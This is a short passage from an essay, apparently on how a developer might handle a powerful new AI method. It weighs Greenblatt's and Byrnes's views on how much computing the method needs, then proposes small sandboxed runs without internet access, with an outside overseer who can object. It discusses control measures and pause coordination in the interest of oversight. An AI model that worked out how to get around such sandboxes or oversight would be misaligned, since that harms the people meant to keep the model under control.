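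How good these options are depends heavily on how much computing the method needs. If Greenblatt is right, only a few companies could build the early versions. Their clusters are hard to hide, a pause would need the agreement of perhaps half a dozen companies and two or three governments, and publishing would be much less dangerous at first. But if the first good version took 10²⁶ operations and better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year, as they have for pretraining, it would fall to 10²³ in a little over six years, and many organisations could afford that. Safety researchers would still have much longer to work than the months Byrnes expects.

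Just after the experiment, the developer wouldn't know which of them was right. It makes sense to start with a few small runs at different sizes, which would give some idea of how the computing requirement grows. These should be done in a sandbox without internet access and with few people informed. At least one of those people should work for an outside body with the power to object. Otherwise, a company that had just found a way to overtake all its competitors would alone decide how far to go.
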